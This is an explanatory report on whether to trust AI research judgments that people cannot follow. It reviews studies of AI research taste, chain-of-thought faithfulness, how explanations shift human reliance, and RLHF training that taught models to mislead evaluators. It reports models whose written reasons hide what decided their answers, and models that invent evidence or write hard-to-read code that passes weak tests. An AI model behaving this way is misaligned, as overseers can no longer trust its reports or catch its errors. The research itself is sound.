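# Whether to trust AI research judgments that humans cannot follow

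## What is research judgment, and when is it illegible?

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell, before the evidence is in, which questions, experiments and conclusions are likely to prove good. A supervisor uses it to steer a student away from a topic, and a grant panel uses it to pick one proposal out of thirty. AI systems now make such judgments too, sometimes without giving reasons that a person could use. Anyone in charge of research done partly by AI has to decide what to do with those judgments. This problem matters a good deal in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do.

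Suppose an alignment team has money for one project. Project A would build a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Project B would study how a model's goals shift when developers train it on text written by other models. The team prefers A. It gives both proposals to an AI system, which recommends B, and nobody on the team can see why.

That answer is a verdict, meaning a single output of research judgment. The team is the overseer, the person or group that must decide whether to act on the verdict. The team preferred A, so if it funds B because of the verdict, it defers, which means acting on another's verdict instead of its own when the two differ. If it stays with A, it overrides the system. The verdict is illegible if a competent overseer cannot follow its actual grounds, even if it comes with an explanation.

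### What the judgment covers, and why people struggle to explain it

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems against human experts, divides AI research into implementation and taste. Implementation is coding, debugging and running experiments. Taste is choosing problems, choosing experiments and interpreting results. The test keeps the two apart by having the person or model under test only describe experiments and read the reports, while a separate coding agent builds and runs them.

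Choosing between A and B means choosing a problem. Choosing an experiment is a similar decision on a smaller scale. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), an experiment is worth running when nobody can be sure of the outcome but the researcher's expectation about it is good enough to act on. To interpret results, the strongest human experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much a score varied between repeated runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

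That last habit is easy to write down as a rule. Much of the rest of research judgment is harder to write down, partly because, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, a researcher doing open-ended work has to pick a direction before any checkable objective exists. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes an automated research loop for robot navigation, similarly points out that the metric the loop optimises can't determine what to run next, what to abandon or which result deserves a closer look. A loop guided only by the metric tends to keep refining its current best configuration. The system therefore sends every such decision to a software oracle that holds one researcher's taste, much as a student would ask a supervisor.

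In people, much of this judgment is tacit, meaning they can use it without being able to explain it. *Research Taste*, a topic page on GreaterWrong, a forum where alignment researchers write, defines it as an intuition. There is some evidence on how much discussion helps. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, which is about as close as published work comes to the choice between A and B. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, their estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, compared with about 50% by chance. Afterward, it was 68%, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the other pair, so the rise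 does not come only from partners persuading each other, though some of it may come from dropping the unsure answers.

Some of the disagreements turned out to be trivial, such as one person misreading a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work at all. So conversation does bring some reasons to the surface. But if researchers could fully state what they go by, two of them reading the same proposals ought to agree more often than this. (Low agreement may also mean that some of them judge badly, and the figures cannot separate the two.)

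Unexplained verdicts are already common in research. People often act on a senior colleague's hunch, usually because they have seen that colleague's earlier hunches turn out well. They are relying on a track record, meaning a set of past verdicts whose correctness somebody later established independently of the judge.

### Three kinds of illegibility

The team with projects A and B might be in any of three situations, and they need different remedies.

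In the simplest case, the system gives no reasons. It returns only an answer, such as "B", perhaps with a probability. Chess engines work like this. Carter observes in *The Legibility Problem* that top engines often play moves people cannot fully understand, and that players trust them anyway because the engines are clearly stronger. A team using such a system can try to get reasons by asking for them, training the system to supply them, or examining its internal workings. If that fails, the team has only the system's record of results to go on, as chess players do.

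Or the system gives false reasons. It writes a lucid page arguing that A's detector will stop working whenever developers retrain the model. The page is persuasive, and it has nothing to do with what produced the verdict. Trehan and Chopra's experiment shows the sort of thing that could be at work instead. They asked eight models to think step by step and choose between two research directions, then presented the same pair in the opposite order. Depending on the model, the choice changed for between 12.5% and 28.7% of the pairs. In those cases the order of the options made the difference, and it is hard to imagine a written argument owning up to that. (Trehan and Chopra scored only the final choices, so what the models wrote in these cases is an open question.)

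Asking for more explanation doesn't help when the stated reasons are false, because the AI will give more false reasons. The team has to test the explanation it already has. It can swap the order of the proposals, or rewrite A so that the detector survives retraining, and see whether the verdict changes. If B still wins by the same margin after the rewrite, the objection about retraining probably didn't decide the verdict. False reasons are also the easiest of these problems to miss, because the verdict looks legible.

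In the remaining situation, the reasons are real and written down, but people cannot understand them. Carter worries about AI systems whose findings rest on concepts that do not map onto human ones. Length can also make reasons hard to follow. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* raises the prospect of models writing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. The remedy is to translate the argument or break it into pieces small enough for someone to check. Carter wants research groups to build systems for this purpose, designed to explain findings rather than make discoveries. If a translation simplifies too much, however, it gives the team a false reason.

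Whether the reasons for a judgment are legible depends on who is reading them and how much time they have. *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a philosophical blog essay, uses the term "epistemic opacity" for cases where the person who has to decide cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. A 40,000-word argument may be legible to a team that has three months to read it, but not if the same team needs to finish before a budget meeting on Friday.

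### Following a result and checking it

People can sometimes check a result without being able to follow how it was reached. In July 2026 an AI model, Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes the counterexample as a list of polynomials that a mathematician can verify by hand. Although it was hard to find, checking it doesn't require understanding how the model found it.

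A richer example came from theoretical computer science in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of points. For decades nobody lowered either exponent, so computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and they based claims about the difficulty of many other problems on these two hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, though these improvements have no practical use so far.

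Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security rests on a related problem being hard. The model instead produced a faster algorithm for the problem itself, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic passed this to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They worked to understand it, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. After they finished writing, Anthropic used a model to certify the main results in Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof.

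So in this case people understood the proof before a computer certified it, but the theorem would be just as trustworthy if the order had been reversed. Someone who cannot follow a line of the argument can still rely on the Lean check, because the check does not depend on the reliability of the person or AI that wrote the proof. People's understanding has also kept growing. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, by Karingula and Lovett (2026), gave a simpler argument with weaker exponents that same month, again with AI help. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), gave a different route to a fast 3SUM algorithm.

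A proof checker covers only the statements that someone has put into formal language. The Lean work for a follow-up paper, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), caught three errors in a draft but left out the running times, which are much of the point of an algorithm. A person still has to read exactly what the computer certified.

The 3SUM result also involved research judgment. The algorithm adapts an old method for multiplying matrices, built on an identity due to Arnold Schönhage, and skips the operations used only to compute entries that aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Choosing Schönhage's identity and leaving the assigned task to attack the assumption underneath it were both the kind of choice that researchers attribute to taste. But people can accept the theorem without knowing the reasons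 for either choice, because they can check the proof, and bad choices would not have produced one.

The verdict on project B is like the choice of identity, except that no theorem follows to confirm it. No program can take "fund B" as input and return a pass or a fail. Baig and colleagues scored against human agreement because many questions in AI safety have no verifiable answer. Even on the 92 pairs of proposals left after they filtered for strong confidence and a clear gap in scores, they put agreement among researchers at only 77%.

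Waiting for the result only partly shows whether the team chose well, because if it funds B, it will learn how B went but never what A would have produced. Kanke avoided this problem by having a separate AI agent attempt every experiment that the models under test proposed, including the ones they ranked last. This was practical because the median experiment took 12 minutes to implement. Running both A and B would be much harder because each would take a year.

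Carter argues that people will always need some degree of legibility, since they cannot deploy a discovery they cannot interpret. That may hold for a new material or a new theory, but medicine requires less. People have taken the diabetes drug metformin for some 70 years without anyone fully understanding how it works, though only after a long chain of animal studies and clinical trials. The team can act on a funding verdict without understanding it or testing it, by moving its money to B in an afternoon.

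### Why the question is pressing

AI systems already do a large share of the work at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

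People have kept the job of choosing what to work on. At OpenAI they set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Kanke cites a May 2026 assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no sign that any of four frontier laboratories left research agendas or budgets to AI agents. The case of projects A and B is thus somewhat ahead of current practice.

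Human research judgment may not stay ahead of AI judgment for long. As experiments become easier to run, a team can run far more of them and spends more of its time deciding which ones to run. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Evidence on how good AI judgment already is remains mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn found the best model ahead of their experts at designing experiments, while Baig and colleagues found models behind researchers at choosing between safety proposals. A safety team might still want AI help, because Baig and colleagues warn that if automated AI development outpaces the work on its risks, it might become necessary to automate that work too.

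## Do AI systems already have research judgment they cannot explain?

In 2025 a language model learned to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in experiments. It learned from past winners with no reasons attached, and it gave no reasons for its predictions. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that an AI system can have research judgment it cannot explain.

To show fully that an AI system has research judgment it cannot explain, researchers would need to establish both that its verdicts are good and that it cannot put its reasons into words. Most studies address only one of these. Studies also differ over what makes a verdict good. Some check it against the result of an experiment, and others against the decision of an institution such as a journal, or against what other researchers think.

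### Predicting which idea will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could pick the better of two competing research ideas. Each pair came from a single AI conference paper that had tried both ideas on the same benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. The model read a summary of each idea, without the results, and notes on older papers that a search agent had found, then predicted the winner. This is much like choosing between two projects, although here both had already been run.

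Wen and colleagues used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the answer could not have been in its training data. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and in the last round of spot checks they found 2.5% of the labels wrong.

GPT-4.1 got 51.4% of the test pairs right before fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) and 77.0% afterwards. Each training example ended with only the name of the winner.

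Random guessing would score 25% on this test, because Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answer changed. The starting score, near 50%, could come from a model that has no ability to pick the better idea but answers consistently, or from one that has some ability but sometimes changes its answer when the order changes. Some of the 26-point gain may therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than better judgment.

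The comparison with people is much less certain than the gain from training. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and had panels of five vote on 45 of the harder pairs. The panels' majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the tuned system on 29 (64.4%). If the system and the panels made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 23 pairs, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five even if they were equally good. Taking the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%). The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than a team would spend before committing a year of work.

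The system might also have learned a shallow rule, such as always picking the newer idea, which could work well because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead the system either. They then tested 289 other features, suggested by a language model, that the system might favour. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it pointed to the wrong one. The system therefore relies on such features a little, most visibly by favouring complicated or specialised ideas, but none of them accounts for its accuracy. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which is also evidence against a simple shortcut.

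Wen and colleagues still say they cannot rule out that the system relies on spurious features. Their cleanest check used ideas that had never appeared online, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each putting into practice. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (64%), which is encouraging, but the sample is small and the rate is lower than 77%.

### What happened when the model reasoned first

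Wen and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-4.1 to write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, before naming a winner. They had GPT-4.1 write several arguments about each training pair, discarded those that ended in the wrong answer, and trained it on one of the rest. The resulting model scored 48.0% on the test when they picked that argument at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it. Training on answers with reasons therefore lowered accuracy by about three points, whereas training the same base model on bare answers, with pairs from the same source, had raised it by 26.

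Wen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to imitate bad arguments. If so, what it knows about research ideas may still be possible to put into words. GPT-4.1 was performing near chance when it wrote those arguments, so many of them were probably unsound. Discarding the ones with wrong answers doesn't help much, because with only two possible answers, a bad argument will often reach the right one by luck.

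If they are right, the result is weak evidence for inexpressible judgment, because it shows only that poor reasons make poor training material. The 77% system returns only a name, so its judgment is unexplained, but that doesn't mean it can't be explained. To find out, someone would have to train a model on sound arguments and see whether it still fell short of 77%.

Sound arguments may be hard to find, though. The human experts wrote a rationale for every prediction, and their panels were right about half the time.

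### Learning from journals

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern, with a better test of reasoning but a less reliable standard for the right answer. The study reduced recent articles from eight fields to short pitches that kept the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts in the field had drawn up four tiers of journals, and the model had to identify which tier had published each article. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

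Gong and colleagues fine-tuned several models, most of them small, on a few thousand pitches per field, each labeled only with its tier. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

They recruited human judges only in management, using 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The best tuned model placed 59.2% of 120 pitches in the right tier. The experts' majority vote was correct on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where it was not tied. Eleven frontier models (the most capable general models available in March 2026) averaged 31.1% when given a written rubric. The expert figure may understate what a real editorial board can do, because each pitch received only about three votes.

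The tuned models were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. The management experts were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Calibration like the models' would give an overseer who gets no reasons some indication of which verdicts to rely on. Gong and colleagues propose using the models for triage, with people handling the uncertain cases.

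They also tried to train a model to reason about the management pitches with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This partly avoids the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the model was free to find arguments that led to correct labels and did not have to copy ones written in advance. It scored 40.3%, higher than the frontier models, but the four models tuned on bare labels scored between 55.0% and 59.2%.

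Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgment is tacit, and that it passes to a model more reliably through examples than through spelled-out reasoning. It is better evidence for that view than the result from Wen and colleagues, but it comes from a single training set-up in a single field. Another of their findings complicates it. When the model's reasoning and its final label agreed, accuracy came close to that of the directly tuned models, and when they diverged, accuracy collapsed. So at least some of the shortfall came from answers that didn't follow from the argument. (Agreement may also just mark the easier pitches.)

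### Does a journal's tier measure quality?

Gong and colleagues describe a journal's tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit. They warn that a model trained on tiers may inherit the field's preference for incremental work and dominant approaches. Several of their results suggest that the models learned a good deal about such preferences.

The skill transferred poorly to other fields. GPT-4.1, tuned on management, scored 55.0% in that field but averaged 37.9% in the other seven. That is still above chance, but a general sense of what makes a good research question should have carried over better. The skill also became less accurate over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The version trained on older articles also rated far too many pitches as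 exceptional. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising competition for space in the top journals. If so, a pitch could drop out of the top tier even though the idea was just as good.

Gong and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of management pitches and asked which was better. The tuned version agreed with the journals' ranking 84.3% of the time, and the untuned version 76.0%. So the untuned model could already reproduce much of the journals' ordering. It seems to have mostly lacked knowledge of where the field draws the lines between tiers. Six of the 11 frontier models never used the bottom tier, so they misplaced the quarter of pitches that belonged there. The human experts had a milder version of this problem. They barely agreed on which tier a pitch belonged in, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

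A field's habits have some value, because editors see the whole paper and their decisions reflect a lot of experience with which questions turn out to be productive. But this benchmark can't separate that experience from fashion, and a funder choosing between two untried projects needs only the experience.

### Directing a whole project

Experimental results are a firmer standard, and Jaffe and Sherburn used them to judge a whole series of decisions. Each of their eight tasks was a small AI research project, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or human expert chose which experiments to run within a budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip, and performance on held-out data determined the final score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

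The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it might be only slightly more efficient than the best experts or more than four times as efficient. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multiplier varies greatly between them.

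The rate of progress also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final score relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. These rates can differ because improvement often slows late in a project. If an expert gains very little in the last 15 hours, a model that reaches the same score early gets a high multiplier without producing a much better result. The slower trend matters more to anyone who cares more about the quality of the result than the compute needed to reach it.

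These projects were also unusually well defined, with a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the model was compared with experts who had seen the rule. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

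Reasoning in words seemed to help here, unlike in Gong and colleagues' study. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with the amount of text it wrote while directing the research. In a version where Jaffe and Sherburn kept the model thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping an experiment early. That version was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard one, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. Overall, these results suggest that some of the model's research judgment depends on its written reasoning, but they don't show whether the text states the actual grounds for each choice.

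Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on real work. It chose sessions in which a researcher was working on an open-ended problem with Claude and went in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were shown only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

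These figures show newer models doing better, at least as judged by another Claude. But 51% does not mean the models match researchers, because the test covers only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A model could win most of these comparisons and still have worse judgment overall, because it might choose badly where the researcher chose well.

### Matching other researchers' opinions

Baig and colleagues scored models against researchers' preferences instead of results. On 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, the best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, well below the paper's estimate of 77% for experienced researchers. Most other models were near chance, including some that lead on general tests of AI agents.

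Both numbers are uncertain. The margin of error for each model is roughly plus or minus 10 points. The 77% comes from a slightly unusual procedure that compares two proposals' scores even though different researchers may have given them. A more common measure, which includes only pairs where the same researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

Each proposal had been written in response to a question, and Fable 5 gave too much credit to proposals that answered their question well, although its instructions told it not to. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got most of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, wrong. This looks more like a fixable bias than a general inability to tell good proposals from bad ones.

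More reasoning helped Fable 5 here too. It went from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both formats.

However, agreement with researchers is a limited test of judgment, because a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks every time it was right and they were wrong. Some disagreements also have no correct answer. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could in principle settle. They attributed another 21% to different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, which an experiment could not settle. A model can also raise its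 score by learning to please particular researchers. When given examples of past preferences, some models started checking which techniques individual researchers liked, much as a model trained on journals can learn what editors like.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, encountered a similar difficulty in political economy. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading figure in the field, without knowing which was which. Designs by GPT-4, an early model, beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost every model released since January 2026 has outperformed him on design. The models mostly lost on the importance of their questions, but the doctoral students did not consistently agree about that either. So the models may lack a sense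 of which questions matter, or there may be no shared standard for them to learn.

Researchers also show their opinions through the work they go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and compared the models' research proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals' ideas overlapped with those in the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers' ideas overlapped with one another. For the literature cited, the figure was 26%.

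Low overlap might mean that the models had different good ideas, so Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. The proposals scored 4 points out of 100 lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest on expected success, so they don't look like good ideas that humans missed. Llama 4 Scout's ideas overlapped most with the human papers but got the lowest ratings from reviewers, so overlap is a poor way to rank models. None of the six models was among the strongest available, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

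### Which studies show judgment without reasons?

| Study | What counts as right | Good judgment? | Judgment the system cannot express? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Experimental results | Yes, though its lead over experts is uncertain | Gives no reasons; nobody tested whether it could give good ones |
| Gong and colleagues | Journal tier | Good at predicting journals; less clear for merit | Some evidence, from one attempt to train reasoning |
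| Jaffe and Sherburn | Experimental results | Yes, on tidy projects | Evidence points the other way: more reasoning helped |
| Anthropic's comparison, reported by BeInCrypto | Another model's view with hindsight | Improving, on selected cases | No test |
| Baig and colleagues | Agreement with researchers | Weak so far | Evidence points the other way for the best model |
| Hall and Myers | Graders' preferences | Yes for designs, mostly no for questions | No test |
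| Zhong and colleagues | Overlap with later papers, and blind review | Weak, in models below the frontier | No test |

The two studies that make the strongest case for inexpressible judgment both trained models on labels without explanations. A model trained only to answer "A" or "B" will give only those answers, even if different training might have enabled it to explain them. The missing explanations are therefore partly a result of how researchers built these systems, though an overseer who has to use one today must still work without them.

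Wen and colleagues' explanation also implies that reasoning should start to help once models can write better arguments about research, and the results for Fable 5 and Opus 5.0 fit that. Gong and colleagues report an apparent exception. Across all eight fields, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without it. But GPT-5.5 had no training on the tiers and was not far above chance either way, so it had little skill for reasoning to improve. Gong and colleagues' reinforcement learning result is harder to dismiss, because that model learned from the tiers and still scored well below the models that gave no reasons.

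The difference in performance between models trained on bare answers and models trained with reasoning roughly measures how much of their judgment they have not put into words. The difference was 29 points in Wen and colleagues' experiment and 19 points in Gong and colleagues' experiment in management. Better training in reasoning could narrow both gaps, but neither experiment shows by how much.

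## Can the system be made to give reasons that people can check?

A system that answers only "B" may still be able to give reasons. The team choosing between projects A and B could ask it for an explanation, train it to write arguments that a weaker reader can check, or have a second system argue against its answer while a person judges. Researchers have studied all three approaches, mostly with questions whose answers they already knew.

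### Does the written reasoning contain the real reason?

Getting a model to give reasons takes little effort, because most current models write a chain of thought anyway. It is harder to find out whether that text mentions what decided the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting the cause themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young had another model judge whether the chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint.

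The models admitted using the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate was 79.4% when the hint came from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young reports that an earlier version of the test, Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of an admission, so the percentages depend on the test as well as the model.

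In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers meant for the user. A team that read only the final recommendation would therefore miss most of these admissions.

In practice the hint would probably be less obvious. The system might read the team's email and work out that the lead researcher favours project B. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation. It gave 15 models questions along with signs of the user's preference, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. Some signs stated the preference outright, while others, such as emails and browsing history, left the model to infer it. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to tailor it if the sign came through a tool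 rather than the user's message, and less likely if the preference was implied rather than stated. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven of them. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became more likely to leave the tailoring unrecorded when the sign was in the user's message.

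Planted hints test only the influences that researchers think to plant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that researchers had not chosen in advance. They studied hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which are somewhat like choosing among proposals. A language model suggested factors that might matter. The researchers then added each factor to the applications or removed it, and looked for factors that changed decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. When the decision flipped, the model mentioned religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one case, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in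 the other. Effects this small would change few verdicts, but they could decide a close one.

Explanations can leave things out and still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its other decisions. The observer saw one decision, such as a patient's diagnosis, and guessed what the model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without the model's explanation. If an explanation raised the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it would close 9 of the 30 percentage points between 70% and perfect accuracy, or 30% of the gap. Across 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other, stronger models, so they probably contain some information that an outsider lacks.

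However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. But it did swerve when the men and women swapped places.

Close reading doesn't reliably show which parts of a chain of thought mattered, either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. Two steps in one solution looked almost alike because both suggested there might be a mistake, but one made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text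 did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the achievable score.

Editing the input is a safer way to test a stated reason, and the team could do this by rewriting project A. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was given a short piece of code for generating random numbers and misdescribed it in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it. A full investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

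Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None of them helped it foresee the effects of such edits any better than reading the transcript alone. (They excluded methods that alter the internal activity, which might do better.)

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Even an accurate explanation is useful to the team only if it helps them tell a good verdict from a bad one. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for people who also saw an explanation. The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

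AI explanations have become much more fluent since then, but people often respond to them in the same way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict things like whether a student would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o. When given written explanations, people followed its predictions more often but were no more accurate overall, apparently because they also followed the wrong predictions more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet their effect on how often people followed advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, people will score better by following it more, even if they can't spot any of its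 mistakes.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found an exception. Their participants answered ten law-school admission questions, six of which the AI got right. People who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. People who also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5%, and they answered 72.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with the AI's 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was large. On visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate.

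One likely reason is that a logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Sources can also give readers something to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. Only part of the case for project B would be checkable in this way. The team can look up whether detectors have failed after retraining, but not whether the results of project B will matter in two years.

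Questioning the system further could make things worse. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. These conversations were much more persuasive than just stating the answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The team would have to wait a year or more for feedback on project B.

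### What happens when training rewards approval

Developers could try to improve explanations by rewarding the ones people approve of. This is close to a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. After the training, people approved of the models' output more often, but it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training.

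The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and, even when wrong, passed the sort of simple tests that the evaluators wrote. The models were small, and the evaluators had only three to ten minutes per item. A team with three months would catch more, though it would also face harder arguments.

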